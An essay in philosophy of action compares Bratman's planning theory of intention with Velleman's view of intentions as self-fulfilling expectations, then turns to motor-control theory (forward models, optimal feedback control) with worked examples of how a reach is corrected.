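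Bratman imagines playing a video game in which he steers a missile towards a target. He is good at such games, but this one is difficult and he doubts that he will succeed. He hits the target in just the way he was trying to. It seems clear that he hits it intentionally, and a defender of the Simple View can add that he intended to hit it. This is not yet a problem for the view, because people can intend things that they are not confident of achieving.

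He then plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He still hits target 1 intentionally, so on the Simple View he intended to hit it. But he was trying equally hard to hit target 2, with as much skill and as little confidence, so he must have intended to hit that as well. Intending to hit both is also acceptable, since for all he knew he could have hit both.

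The last version links the two machines. If both missiles are about to hit their targets at the same time, the machines shut down, so he knows that he cannot hit both. There is a reward for hitting either one. He decides to play both games anyway, because this improves his chances of hitting something, and his skill brings the missile to target 1. Bratman's argument can be set out in five steps:

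1. He hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, he therefore intends to hit target 1.
3. His attitude to target 2 is the same, so he also intends to hit target 2.
4. He knows that he cannot hit both, so having both intentions would make him irrational.
5. He is not irrational, because trying for each target is a sensible way to pursue the reward.

It follows that the Simple View is false. Bratman concludes that the player intends to hit neither target, although he is trying to hit each.

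One could reject step 4 by applying the consistency norm only to future-directed intentions. Bratman replies that he might have planned the games that morning as part of his day, and that his intentions would still belong to that plan when he started to play. He also finds it implausible to exempt present-directed intentions from the norm, since we do not hold beliefs about the present to a lower standard than beliefs about the future. The first reply does not cover someone who starts playing on a whim, and anyone who thinks present-directed intentions are a different kind of state will not be persuaded by the second.

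The player may have a good reason to be inconsistent if intending to hit each target is the best way to win. Bratman replies that the player only has to try to hit each target, and can do that without intending to hit either.

Step 1 could also be challenged, because the player may have intentionally hit *one of the two targets* without intentionally hitting target 1 in particular. Bratman accepts this kind of description for a different case, in which someone with a single gun can aim only at the general area of two neighbouring targets. But in the linked games the player guides his attempt at each target separately. He adjusts one missile by watching target 1, and he stops when he sees that he has hit that target. This seems a good reason to say that he hit target 1 intentionally.

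In Bratman's video game example, one of the player's hands keeps correcting its missile's course towards target 1, so a hit on target 1 is the reference state for those corrections. If Bratman is right that the player does not intend to hit target 1, we cannot always infer what someone intends from the state towards which she corrects her behaviour.

### Acts that are intentional but not intended

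Bratman still thinks the player intends something, perhaps to try to hit each target, or to hit one of the two. To relate this intention to hitting target 1, Bratman introduces the term "motivational potential". An act is in the motivational potential of an intention if, given the agent's beliefs and desires, she could perform that act intentionally in the course of carrying out the intention. Hitting target 1 meets this condition, even if the player intends only to try.

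Bratman acknowledges that the term marks the gap between intention and intentional action without explaining it. He sketches an explanation for cases like the games. Someone does a thing intentionally if she wants to do it and for that reason intends to try, she does it in the way she was trying to while carrying out that intention, and her success depends "in an appropriate way" on her skills. He still has to say which ways are appropriate, which is the difficulty the nervous climber example raised for the causal theory.

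Motivational potential also covers some foreseen side effects. Suppose a runner intends to run a marathon and knows that the race will wear down his sneakers, which are a family heirloom. If he is conscious of this while he runs, Bratman would say that he wears them down intentionally. But he doesn't intend to wear them down, since he isn't disposed to look for ways of doing so.

The same can be true of parts of an action. A basketball player has to stop on his left foot to shoot a jump shot, but if he is skilled enough, he need only intend to shoot. If he has recently injured that foot and notices that he is stopping on it, he may stop on it intentionally while still intending only to shoot.

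Bratman takes another example from Gilbert Harman. A driver squeezes into a tight parking space, knowing that she will scratch the next car. She scratches it intentionally, but she does not intend to scratch it. If she did, she would be disposed to check whether she had scratched it and to make up for any failure. But if she somehow missed the car, she would not go back to scratch it.

This test is useful but not sufficient, because the video-game player keeps track of target 1 and corrects his misses. On Bratman's account, his attitude lacks the other half of an intention's role. An intention to hit target 1 would have stopped him, if he was rational, from also intending to hit target 2, but his actual attitude doesn't limit his other plans in this way.

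The side-effect examples are less secure than the linked games. *Rational and Social Agency* includes surveys by Alfred Mele and Fiery Cushman in which ordinary people disagreed, as philosophers do, about whether people bring about side effects intentionally. Someone who denies that the runner ruins his sneakers intentionally can still accept the argument from the games, because hitting the target is not a side effect.

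### What is left for the present-directed intention

At six o'clock, Bratman's intention to take a cab later becomes an intention to take one now. It moves him to act on his decision, and it keeps him looking when the first cab drives off. In *Control*, a later section of *Conscious Intentions*, Pacherie complains that on this view present-directed intentions are little more than "transmission belts" for the motivational force of earlier ones. That is slightly unfair, since Bratman says their basic role includes guiding present conduct, and looking for a second cab is a form of correction. But he says little about how the guiding works, and he does not think intentions have to include the details of a movement.

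He defends this last point against Michael Moore, a legal philosopher who held that every voluntary act involves an intention to make the relevant bodily movement. Bratman agrees with Moore that something must start, monitor and correct our movements, since otherwise it would be a mystery why they usually bring about what we intend. But he denies that the representations that do this have to be intentions. He compares them with the representations involved in seeing. A stick partly under water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight, so she has a sensory representation of a bent stick without believing that the stick is bent.

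A man who is convinced his arm is paralysed might still try to raise it. A representation of the arm going up may help direct his attempt, but he cannot rationally intend to raise an arm he is sure will not move. Bratman calls such representations "executive". When someone opens a window, she intends to open it, while executive representations may specify and monitor the movements of her hand.

Bratman thus has a clear division of labour, though it depends heavily on his decision to count a state as an intention only if it plays a part in planning. That decision leaves open whether such a state also contributes to the finer corrections.

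Ferrero (2008), in *What good is a diachronic will?*, suggests how a plan could do more while an activity is going on. He describes a driver who compares two highways to the same city, chooses one, and from then on only has to stay in her lane and follow the traffic. Once she has made the turn, she no longer needs to think about the whole journey. Someone building an arch, by contrast, must fit each stage into the whole, and if she stops before placing the keystone, the arch may collapse. Ferrero argues that in activities like this, the agent has to keep the whole in mind to see which step comes next. An intention could then guide her throughout the work, even if something else controlled the movements of her fingers.

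### Velleman's objections

In *What Good Is a Will?* (2007), David Velleman raises three objections to Bratman's account of what intentions are for. One concerns spontaneous acts, such as taking a cookie someone unexpectedly offers. According to Pacherie, Bratman holds that every intentional action involves a present-directed intention, whether or not a future-directed one came before it. But an intention to take the cookie doesn't carry out an earlier decision, start further planning or help anyone coordinate, so it is hard to see what purpose it serves on Bratman's account.

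Bratman had worried about similar cases since 1984. If you unexpectedly throw him a ball and he reaches up and catches it, he controls the catch; it isn't a reflex like blinking. But he was unsure whether catching the ball involves an intention. In 1994 he suggested that such acts may be voluntary and directed at a goal without being either intentional or unintentional. This might be true of catching the ball, but somebody who accepts a cookie after a moment's thought surely takes it intentionally.

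In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) maintains that almost all our intentional activity belongs to longer activities that we have partly planned. If so, few acts are wholly spontaneous, but the objection still applies to those few. Ferrero points out that Velleman treats deciding on the spot together with settling matters well in advance, although pragmatic accounts like Bratman's were designed to explain settling matters in advance. This point helps Bratman if he wants only a theory of planning, but it doesn't help him explain why present-directed intentions accompany unplanned acts.

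Pacherie gives the most direct reply, that a present-directed intention serves to monitor and control the action. Unplanned acts can go wrong just as Ruth's visit did. If the plate moves or the cookie is stuck to it, the person has to adjust. On this view, the intention is useful even when no planning is involved. Pacherie recognises that a sceptic could accept this role but still call it marginal, arguing that most corrections are automatic. Her reply therefore succeeds only if some corrections depend on the intention.

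Velleman also argues that settling a question early is sometimes pointless. A voter has good reason to start thinking about the candidates before election day, but casting a ballot requires no special preparation, so she seems to gain nothing by deciding before she enters the booth. Deciding early may even be a disadvantage, since a settled intention would make her slower to respond to late news.

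Pacherie thinks that this objection, like the one about spontaneous acts, is serious, and her point about control does not answer it. A voter who decides in the booth can mark her ballot just as accurately as one who decided last week. A defender of Bratman could reply that the early decider can stop comparing candidates and spend her time on something else. She also need not lose much, because a reasonable habit of reconsideration would lead her to reopen the question if there were serious news. These replies explain why deciding early is sometimes useful to a voter, but they don't explain why she should do it when she has time to spare and enjoys following the campaign. Bratman can probably accept that, since a capacity can be worth having even if it is sometimes better not to use it.

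The remaining objection is to Bratman's view that people can intend to do something without believing that they will do it, although he thinks it irrational to intend it while believing that they will not. His example is a cyclist who plans to stop at a bookstore on the way home. The cyclist knows that he tends to ride on "automatic pilot" and may well forget, so he has no firm belief either way. Velleman asks why the norms of planning should apply to the cyclist. If he is agnostic about whether he will stop, it is unclear why he should have to work out how to get there or avoid making other plans for the same time. In his lecture notes *Velleman on Intention*, Holton (2009) also doubts that Bratman can explain why intentions must be consistent.

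Pacherie finds this objection exaggerated. Bratman holds that an intention normally supports the belief that one will act on it, so the cyclist is an exception. And the cyclist can still plan, by deciding what to do if he stops and what to do if he forgets. She concedes that this works only if such doubts are rare, since otherwise people would have to prepare for too many possibilities.

Bratman explains the trouble with a compromise between his view and Velleman's, which would require the agent to believe only that she will probably do what she intends. Rational intentions ought to be capable of combining into one rational plan, but under this requirement some could not. Suppose somebody is 60 per cent sure that she will go to a concert and 60 per cent sure that she will finish an essay, and that neither affects the other. She should be only 36 per cent sure of doing both (0.6 × 0.6), so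 she could rationally intend each but not the two together.

Bratman originally defended the norms on the grounds that following them generally helps people get what they care about. *Rational and Social Agency* reports Kieran Setiya's objection that this gives someone no reason to follow a norm in a particular case where it brings no benefit, and that following it there just because it is useful in general would be "rule worship". According to Stone's 2019 review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman further argues in that book that people govern their own lives only if their practical commitments are coherent enough to "speak for" them. When someone's intentions conflict, there is no reason to identify her with one of them more than another.

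Stone doubts that the norms need this further defence. If someone said he intended to become a lawyer but had no intention of going to law school, which he knew was necessary, we would ask whether he was joking. Stone concludes that intentions exist to make action coherent, so a state that fails badly enough at this is not an intention, much as something nobody could sleep on is hardly a bed. This explains why we doubt the would-be lawyer's sincerity, but it is less helpful with small lapses. Someone who double-books an afternoon may really intend to keep both appointments, and Setiya can still ask what is wrong with that if no harm comes of it.

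Bratman thinks that inconsistent beliefs do not explain why the would-be lawyer is irrational. On that simpler explanation, the man believes that he will become a lawyer, that he can do so only by going to law school, and that he will not go. Bratman replies, according to another review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, that people can be mistaken about their own intentions. Suppose the man still intends to become a lawyer but sincerely believes that he has given up the idea. He now expects neither to go to law school nor to practise law, so his beliefs are consistent, but his plan still lacks a step that he knows to be necessary. If he is still irrational, as Bratman thinks, inconsistent beliefs cannot be the reason.

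## Velleman: intentions as expectations that make themselves true

David Velleman thinks that an intention is a kind of belief about one's own behaviour. As Holton quotes him, intentions are "self-fulfilling expectations that are motivated by a desire for their fulfillment", and they represent themselves as such. On this account, Bratman's cyclist does not intend to stop at the bookstore if he has no idea whether he will remember to, because intending to stop requires expecting to stop.

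Suppose Ruth intends to go into her colleague's office. On this definition, she expects to go in, and this expectation helps make it happen. She has the expectation because she wants it to come true. She also understands all this, so she expects her expectation to be part of why she goes in.

Holton uses an insomniac to explain why the definition mentions a desire. A man lies in bed believing that he won't fall asleep. He realises that this belief is making itself true by keeping him awake, yet nobody would say that he intends to stay awake. Holton thinks it would be much more plausible to call the belief an intention if the man had it because he wanted to stay awake.

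Even then, the expectation could cause the behaviour in the wrong way. Suppose the man wants to see the sunrise, so he tells himself that he will be awake for it, and his old worry about sleeplessness then keeps him awake. He gets what he wanted because of a belief he formed for that purpose, but he stays awake in much the way that Davidson's climber let go of the rope. Velleman therefore has to specify how an expectation brings about the behaviour. In *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason* (2004), he says that it works through the agent's "inclination to do what he thinks". Worry keeps the man awake instead, so he doesn't stay awake intentionally.

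### The desire to know what one is doing

Velleman traces this inclination to a standing desire to understand one's own behaviour. *Practical Reflection* (Velleman, 2007; first published in 1989) compares the agent to someone looking in a mirror, who is trying to see their own face and is also presenting it to be seen. People similarly try to understand what they do, and they make this easier by doing things they will be able to understand.

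In Ruth's case, the process starts with ordinary motives, such as her wish to see her colleague. Because she also wants to know what she is doing, she holds back until she has some idea of what she is about to do. Going in would make sense given her motives and where she is, and she comes to expect that she will. If she now did something else, she would no longer know what she was doing, so her desire for self-understanding gives her a further motive to go in. When she does go in, she already knows what she is doing, because it is what she expected. In Velleman's view, other motives start the activity and the agent's understanding of it regulates it, so the expectation doesn't have to move her by itself.

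According to Velleman, the knowledge that people want of what they are doing includes an explanation. Someone buying shoes that he doesn't need might stop and ask himself, "What am I doing?" Answering that he is buying shoes he doesn't need would not help him, because it doesn't explain why. Velleman builds a theory of reasons on this point. A reason for doing something is a consideration in light of which doing it would make sense, and this need not be a goal that the action serves. For example, people whistle because they are happy, and the happiness explains the whistling even if they aren't whistling to achieve anything.

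Few people would list self-understanding among their motives. Velleman answers that the desire for it works in the background, like the desire to avoid pain, which affects how people chew and walk downstairs although they rarely think about it. Ally (2025), in *Action, Reason and Will*, doubts the comparison. People who cannot feel pain injure themselves badly, but it is hard to say what would go wrong for someone who had no drive to understand herself. This gives some reason to think the drive is less vital than Velleman suggests, though people could still have it.

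A review of *Practical Reflection* (1992) raises a different doubt. People often try to live up to beliefs about themselves because of their content, as when someone who thinks of herself as generous leaves a large tip. Velleman needs the stronger claim that people are motivated to fulfill their expectations about themselves, whatever those expectations are. If he is right, a man who expects to lose his temper at dinner has some motive to lose it. Velleman could accept this and say that the motive is usually weak. He also cites social psychology research on people's tendency to act in line with how they have already described their actions to themselves, but Ally argues that it doesn't support his theory.

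Velleman also uses the desire for self-understanding to answer a question that Frankfurt left open, which is what makes a process inside a person count as the person's own guidance. He had once allowed that the aim of understanding might belong to some system below the level of the agent, but in his 2004 replies he withdraws this and says that, functionally speaking, the inclination towards this aim *is* the agent. People cannot step back from the drive to understand and deplore it, as they can with their allergies, because reflecting on the drive already exercises it. This excludes the widening of Ruth's pupils. It also seems to exclude the spider, which presumably has no wish to understand what its legs are doing. Velleman says that he is describing the paradigm cases of action, and that how far behaviour can depart from them and still count as action varies with the context.

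### The walker who stops

*Practical Reflection* opens with a man walking along a street who suddenly realises that he doesn't know what he is doing. He knows that he is walking but has forgotten why, so he stops. Velleman thinks he stops because he wants to know what he is doing and is reluctant to carry on until he does.

If this is right, the expectation matters throughout the walk. The man had been walking for some time and nothing was blocking his way, but he stopped when he no longer knew what he was doing. If we test an intention's role by asking what would happen without it, his intention was sustaining the walk.

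But the man may have stopped for another reason. If he was going to the station and has forgotten this, he has lost his destination as well as his understanding of the walk, and he wouldn't know which way to turn at the next corner. Bratman could agree that the man stopped because he lost his intention, but deny that the intention was a belief. To decide between the two explanations, we would need someone who keeps the goal but lacks the desire for self-understanding.

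Ally imagines such a person, born without any drive to understand herself but with a working memory that never fails. She raises her arm at an auction to bid for an antique alarm clock, and Ally thinks she would still know at once what she was doing and why. If so, remembering the goal is enough, without a desire for self-understanding. The case is imaginary, and Velleman would presumably reply that without this desire she is not fully an agent. But he can't use the walker as evidence for that reply, since the walker lost the goal as well.

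Ally adds that such lapses are rare. Someone who cannot remember the name of his childhood street may want to recall it, but this hardly shows that he has a fundamental drive to know street names. We can also easily imagine the walker going on for another hundred yards before noticing anything wrong. Velleman can allow for this, since he recognises that people do some things without fully regulating them, such as idly drumming their fingers. The last hundred yards would then have been mere activity of this sort.

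### Changing the act or changing the expectation

When Ruth pulls the handle and the door stays shut, her expectation no longer matches her situation. But a desire for true beliefs about herself doesn't by itself give her a reason to push. As the reviewer of *Practical Reflection* points out, one can get true beliefs either by changing one's beliefs to fit the facts or by changing the facts to fit one's beliefs. Ruth could restore the match by concluding that she isn't going in after all.

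Anscombe illustrates these two kinds of correction with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match what is in the basket, the detective should correct the record, whereas if the shopping list doesn't match, the shopper should change what is in the basket. In Velleman's theory, one state has to serve as both record and shopping list. It is a belief, like the detective's record, but when it doesn't match the facts, the agent often changes the facts.

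The agent seems to make whichever of the two changes would leave their behaviour making more sense. Ruth still wants to see her colleague and has walked down the corridor to do so, so pushing the door would be easier to understand than standing there doing nothing. If she remembered that he was away that day, going in would no longer make sense, and she would give up the expectation instead. Similarly, the late driver would have found it hard to make sense of speeding just to surprise a friend.

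This is a reasonable answer, but in each case the person's other desires explain much of the decision. Pushing makes sense to Ruth because she wants to get in, and someone who doubts that she has any standing desire for self-understanding could say that her wish to get in is enough to explain why she pushes. Her expectation that she will go in also doesn't determine whether she should push the door, pull harder or knock.

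### Right whichever way she decides

*Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (2016) describes Tamsin, who is deliberating about whether to go to bed or stay up reading and feels free to do either. Velleman explains this feeling by the fact that her expectation will make itself true. If she comes to expect that she will go to bed, she will go, and if she comes to expect that she will read, she will read. The two predictions contradict each other, but either would be correct if she made it. He makes the same point about choosing lunch. You may say what you like about what you will eat, "because you'll have whatever you say". Another way to explain Tamsin's feeling is that her beliefs do not compel her to decide either way while she deliberates.

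Velleman calls this epistemic freedom. Holton, in *Free Will XV*, quotes him distinguishing two ways the future might be open. It is causally open if the present state of the world and the laws of nature leave more than one future possible. It is epistemically open if a correct description of the present, together with those laws, does not dictate how someone must describe the future to describe it correctly. As Holton explains the view, people have epistemic freedom but not causal freedom. Earlier causes may already have settled that Tamsin will decide to go to bed and, as a result, will go. She still would not have been wrong to expect to read, because if she had expected to, she would have. According to the reviewer, Velleman thinks this holds even for someone with conclusive evidence about her own motives that she will do something else.

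The reviewer objects that such an expectation cannot be knowledge, because the agent forms it before she has any justification for it. Tamsin's evidence that she will read is that she expects to, and that she tends to do what she expects. Even if she gains the expectation and this evidence at the same instant, the evidence presupposes that she has formed the expectation. The reviewer compares a customer telling a waiter, "I'll have the salad." The customer is both ordering the salad and predicting that they will have it, but the prediction depends on the order. An intention would likewise consist of a decision and then a belief that rests on the decision.

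The expectation can be true even though it brings about what is expected. The reviewer also argues that it cannot, since a true belief has to conform to facts that do not depend on it. But Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, points out that a belief is correct if things are as the person believes, even if the belief made them so. A child's belief that she will be fed can be true even if it is what prompts her parent to start feeding her.

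But Antill thinks it is puzzling how someone could reason her way to such a belief. Tamsin knows that she will be right whatever she concludes, so being right gives her no reason to conclude one thing rather than the other. Holton's lecture notes contain a purer case, from Rae Langton. A box contains a square of card, and somebody tells you that the card is whatever colour you believe it to be. Langton asks whether you could form a belief about its colour at all, and whether you would be right to if you could.

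Tamsin has more facts to consider than the person with the box, since she may be sleepy or want to know how the novel ends. Velleman would have her consider which choice makes more sense given these facts. Antill proposes instead that people in this position should believe whatever would be best if it were true. He argues that when the person controls the outcome, this is legitimate even though it sounds like wishful thinking, because she can work out what *will* happen by deciding what is to happen.

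Both answers make forming the expectation look much like making a decision, which is close to what the reviewer said. They also help less when the options are evenly matched. If Ruth is equally drawn to the office and the library, and going to either would make equally good sense, she is in much the same position as the person with the box. Yet people choose between evenly matched options all the time. Bratman can say that Ruth simply decides, and then expects to do what she has decided. Velleman has to say that she can simply adopt a belief, which people do not seem able to do about the card.

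### Acting without expecting to succeed

If intentions are beliefs, nobody can intend to do something without believing that he will do it. An older, related claim is that nobody can do something intentionally without knowing that he is doing it. Frey (2023) names Donald Davidson and Keith Donnellan among its early opponents. In Davidson's example, a man presses hard as he writes because he wants to make ten legible carbon copies, but he doubts that the pressure will reach the bottom sheet. If all ten copies come out, he has made them intentionally, even though he didn't believe that he was making them.

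Velleman could adopt Bratman's distinction between what people do intentionally and what they intend. The copier would then intend only to press hard and try for ten copies, and he does expect to do that. But he might lift a corner of the stack, see that the tenth copy is faint and press harder. He wouldn't be correcting his behaviour to fit his expectation that he would *try* to make ten copies, because that expectation was true all along. The reference state is ten legible copies, which he wants but doesn't expect. One could reply that pressing lightly would make no sense for someone trying to make ten copies. That seems true, but again only because of the copier's goal.

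Holton suggests that the copier may have a partial intention as well as a partial belief. Full beliefs have to be consistent with one another, and full intentions may have to be consistent for the same reason. Partial beliefs don't have to be consistent, since someone can be half-confident of each of two things that cannot both happen. If the same is true of partial intentions, Bratman's video-game player could also partially intend to hit each target without being irrational.

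Other philosophers keep Velleman's claim that intentions are beliefs but drop his appeal to a desire for self-knowledge. Marušić and Schwenkler argue in *Intending is Believing* that intending to do something is just believing, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. This seems to give the right result that the insomniac doesn't intend to stay awake, since he bases his belief on past bad nights and not on reasons for staying awake. *Intention as Belief* (2021) goes further and argues that in the fundamental case, intending to do something, believing that one is going to do it and being about to do it are the same thing.

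*Strong cognitivist weaknesses* (Hauthaler, 2023) argues that Marušić and Schwenkler's theory fails to account for various features of intention and how people express it, and that it faces a counterexample. *Why cognitivism?* examines three standard arguments that intending involves believing, and finds none of them compelling. The first is that people use the same words to express both, since "I'm going to phone him" can state an intention or a belief. The second is that people can plan around their own intentions. The third is that if intentions involve beliefs, this would help explain how people know what they are doing. The second does look weak as a general argument, since Bratman's cyclist can plan for both stopping and forgetting to stop.

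In his 2004 replies, Velleman recommends his theory for how much it would explain, including why reasons have authority over us and why the future seems open when we deliberate. He never claimed to have a proof. This is a fair way to argue for a theory, but it gives less support to any part the explanations don't need. For example, if Marušić and Schwenkler can explain intention without a standing desire for self-knowledge, Velleman needs some other reason to think that people have one.

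### A by-product of curiosity?

Velleman's theory gives a use to the intentions that seemed useless on Bratman's account. Someone who takes a cookie on impulse may have nothing to plan, but by intending to take it she knows what she is doing. A voter who makes up her mind early is spared the discomfort of not knowing how she will vote. Pacherie reports that Velleman nevertheless suspects the human will has no purpose of its own, not even self-knowledge, and is a "spandrel", Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's term for a by-product of features that do have a purpose.

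On Velleman's theory, curiosity and self-awareness are enough to give a creature the capacity for intentions, because together they make it want to understand its own behaviour. A curious creature wants to understand what goes on around it, and if it is also self-aware, it realises that this includes what it does itself.

Pacherie replies that curiosity and self-awareness must have a purpose too, or the will would be a by-product of by-products. Understanding its surroundings benefits an animal only if it affects what the animal does, for instance by helping it find food. So curiosity evolved because of its practical benefits. This undermines Velleman's claim that his account is closer to one in which intentions serve knowledge than to one in which they serve action. Pacherie finds it harder to say what self-awareness is for, and looks for the answer in cooperation between people.

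Much of Velleman's hypothesis is compatible with this reply. He holds that curiosity and self-awareness are useful for far more than intending, so he can agree that their usefulness is practical and still regard the will as a by-product. He also compares such origin stories to creation myths. In any case, a capacity's origin doesn't determine what it does now, so a by-product could still control action.

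### Knowing without looking

Someone who is opening a window can usually say so without watching her hands. Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, explains that Anscombe held that without this practical knowledge, what happens would not count as carrying out an intention. *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action* (2022) collects recent versions of the claim. On one version, an agent does something intentionally only if he knows that he is doing it, which Davidson's copier seems to refute. Another adds that agents have this knowledge because they know how to do the thing in question.

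Anscombe meant that the woman knows what is actually happening, not just what she is trying to do. It can seem mysterious how anyone could know without looking that a window is opening. Velleman follows Falvey in giving a reliabilist answer, on which a belief can be knowledge if it is reliably connected with the facts. In practical knowledge the belief leads to the facts, rather than the facts leading to the belief as they do in seeing. The woman intends to open the window, which for Velleman means that she expects to open it, and intentions like hers normally cause the behaviour that makes them true.

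This does not make people infallible. Pacherie notes that, on this reading, if the woman's intention doesn't reliably lead to her opening the window, she doesn't know that she is opening it, and if the window opens anyway, that is an accident and not something she does intentionally.

Velleman accepts that she must have learned by observation what a window is and that she can open it. He claims only that she needs no further observation at the time. Ally thinks this underestimates how much people rely on their senses, and gives the example of a blind person whose guide dog leads her on her usual route to work. It seems unlikely that she could know which street she had reached without information from her senses. Ally also discusses William James's observations of patients who had lost feeling in an arm. With the patient's eyes closed, someone held the arm still and told him to raise it. When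 he opened his eyes, he was astonished to find that it had not moved.

A reliabilist can treat James's patients as exceptions, since people's arms normally go up when they intend to raise them. But they are worrying exceptions, because the patients were as sure as they would have been if the arm had moved. People evidently can't tell just from having an intention whether their bodies are carrying it out. If their confidence is usually justified, something else must ensure that what they do matches what they intend.

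Pacherie argues that Velleman takes this reliability for granted and leaves out the processes that produce it. Ruth's expectation that she would visit her colleague came true only because she corrected her mistakes on the way. If people could not notice and correct such mistakes, their expectations about their own actions would often be false. By Velleman's standard, they would then know much less about what they were doing, and do much less intentionally.

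Velleman could accept this and add control processes to his theory, as part of what connects an intention to the behaviour it causes. His account already gives Ruth a motive to put things right when she finds she isn't doing what she expected. But it doesn't explain how she detects the mismatch or finds a movement that will reduce it. Nor does it explain how her hand gets back on course when a passer-by jostles it, if the correction is over before she notices anything wrong.

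## How a movement is corrected while it is under way

An influential theory explains how Ruth's jostled hand gets back on course in terms of internal models, which are processes in the nervous system that mimic how the body and its surroundings behave. Engineers have used similar models to control robots. The theory covers in detail how a hand reaches its target but includes very little about intentions, so we can use it to ask what is left for an intention to do.

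### A rule for correcting a reach

Suppose Ruth is reaching for a target 30 cm away. When her hand has travelled 24 cm, the target jumps to 34 cm. If nothing corrects the movement, her hand stops at 30 and misses by 4 cm. The simplest rule that would do better is:

x(t+1) = x(t) + k(r − x(t))

Here x(t) is the hand's position at step t, r is the reference state, and k is the gain, the share of the remaining gap that the hand closes in one step. With r = 34 and k = 0.5, the hand is 10 cm from the target and covers half that distance, reaching 29. The next steps take it to 31.5, 32.75 and 33.375, and after six steps it is less than 2 mm from the target. The rule also corrects for disturbances, so if somebody pushes the hand back from 31.5 to 28, the next step takes it to 31.

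With a gain of 0.2, the hand would have reached only 28.88 after three steps. With a gain of 1.5, it would have overshot the target to 39 and then come back to 31.5. With any gain above 2, each miss would have been larger than the last. The reference state r matters even more. If r had stayed at 30 when the target jumped, the hand would have settled at 30, the target's old position.

### Why the nervous system needs to predict

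The rule requires the hand's current position at every step, but signals from the eyes and limbs take time to arrive and be processed. Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan point out that these delays are too long for feedback alone to control rapid movements.

To see why, suppose that the hand has paused at 24 cm and that signals about its position arrive two steps late. The hand moves 5 cm, to 29. For the next two steps the signals still give its position as 24, so it moves another 5 cm each time and reaches 39. It gets as far as 41.5 before the late signals reverse its direction, and then swings back to about 28.4. A lower gain would reduce the swings but also slow the hand.

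The nervous system can avoid this by keeping track of its own commands. If it has just sent a command to move the hand 5 cm from 24, it can work out that the hand should now be at 29 without waiting for visual feedback. If it applies the rule to the predicted position, the hand moves to 29, 31.5 and 32.75, just as it would with no delay.

Pacherie (2008), in *The phenomenology of action*, sets out the parts of such a system. An inverse model starts from the desired state, the current state of the body and the current state of the surroundings, and computes the motor commands that should produce the desired state. While the commands go to the muscles, a copy of them, the efference copy, goes to a forward model, which predicts their result. The system then compares desired, predicted and actual states in pairs:

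| States compared | Example from the reach | Use of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Desired and predicted | The hand should be at 34, but the command will take it only to 29 | Correcting the command before feedback arrives; choosing between possible movements when planning |
| Predicted and actual | The hand should have reached 29, but the senses put it at 27 | Improving the forward model; separating the effects of one's own movement from changes in the world |
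| Desired and actual | The reach ends at 32 instead of 34 | Improving the inverse model, so that the next reach begins with a better command |

Descriptions of the theory differ about which error is used to correct a movement under way. Pacherie (2007), in *The Sense of Control and the Sense of Agency*, says it is the mismatch between predicted and actual states, as does *The Brain in (Willed) Action*, a comparison of brain-imaging studies. The 2008 paper says it is the mismatch between desired and predicted states.

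The disagreement matters less than it seems, because a jumping target and a jostled arm cause different errors. When the target jumps, the hand is exactly where the forward model predicted, so only a comparison with the desired state can reveal that a correction is needed. When somebody jostles the arm, the senses might put the hand at 27 cm instead of the predicted 29. That difference doesn't show where the hand should go, so the system still has to compare 27 with the desired 34, which gives a correction of 3.5 cm instead of 2.5.

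### Evidence for the forward model

The nervous system never has direct access to the body's state. According to Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert (2000), in *Abnormalities in the awareness and control of action*, it estimates that state from signals from the skin and muscles and from the commands it has already sent. If this is right, people's sense of where their limbs are should depend partly on the commands sent to them.

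Phantom limbs seem to support this. Some people who have lost an arm feel at first that they can still move it, but often lose this feeling later. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, suggest that commands to the missing arm still lead the forward model to predict movement, and that the person feels the predicted movement. Since no arm moves, the model gradually adapts until it no longer predicts movement. A mirror that shows the remaining arm in the missing one's place can restore the feeling of movement, presumably because it gives the model feedback that matches the commands again.

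This would also explain why William James's patients were sure that their numb arms had moved. They had a prediction that the arm would rise and no signal to contradict it.

In an experiment that Blakemore and colleagues describe, people used their left hand to move a robotic arm, which made a second arm stroke their right palm with a piece of foam. The experimenters delayed the stroke by up to 300 milliseconds. The longer the delay, the more the stroke tickled, although nobody noticed the delays. According to the theory, the nervous system uses its prediction to cancel the feeling of a self-produced touch, and it cancels less of that feeling when the touch comes late.

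When you move your eyes normally, the world appears to stay still, but when you press gently on an eyelid, it seems to move. Pacherie explains that the forward model predicts the effects of commands to the eye muscles but cannot take the finger's pressure into account, even though you know you are pressing.

This is good evidence that the nervous system predicts the effects of its own commands. It is weaker evidence that the brain computes those commands with a separate inverse model. *Internal models in the cerebellum*, by Wolpert, Miall and Kawato, reviews evidence for both predictive and inverse models in that part of the brain. Its evidence for inverse models comes from the ocular following response, in which the eyes automatically track a moving scene.

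### Correcting only what matters

In the older account, an inverse model produces the commands to move the hand along a desired path. If somebody knocks the hand off that path, the system should bring it back. But suppose Ruth is about to open a door by pushing a long horizontal bar, and a knock moves her hand 4 cm to the left and 2 cm down. The downward shift might make her miss the bar, but the sideways shift makes no difference because she can push the bar anywhere along its length.

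Optimal feedback control explains why she might correct only the downward shift. On this theory, the nervous system continually chooses commands that balance accuracy in the task against the effort of moving, rather than following a fixed path. *Beyond the "urge to move"* traces this trade-off to work by Emanuel Todorov, Michael Jordan and Stephen Scott. The theory still includes the forward model, whose predictions the nervous system combines with sensory input to estimate where the hand is.

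A single step shows how the balance works. Let u be the size of the next correction, w the importance of ending up in the right place, and λ the cost of effort. The total cost is:

C = w(r − x − u)² + λu²

The first term is the cost of the error that remains after the correction, and the second is the cost of making it. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the cheapest correction:

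u = [w / (w + λ)] (r − x)

This is the earlier rule, with k = w/(w + λ). If accuracy and effort matter equally, k is 0.5, as in Ruth's reach. If accuracy matters four times as much as effort, k rises to 0.8. For sideways errors along the push bar, w is 0, so k is also 0, and the hand stays where the knock left it. Fuller versions of the theory add up the penalties for error and effort over the whole movement, so the gain can change as the hand gets closer.

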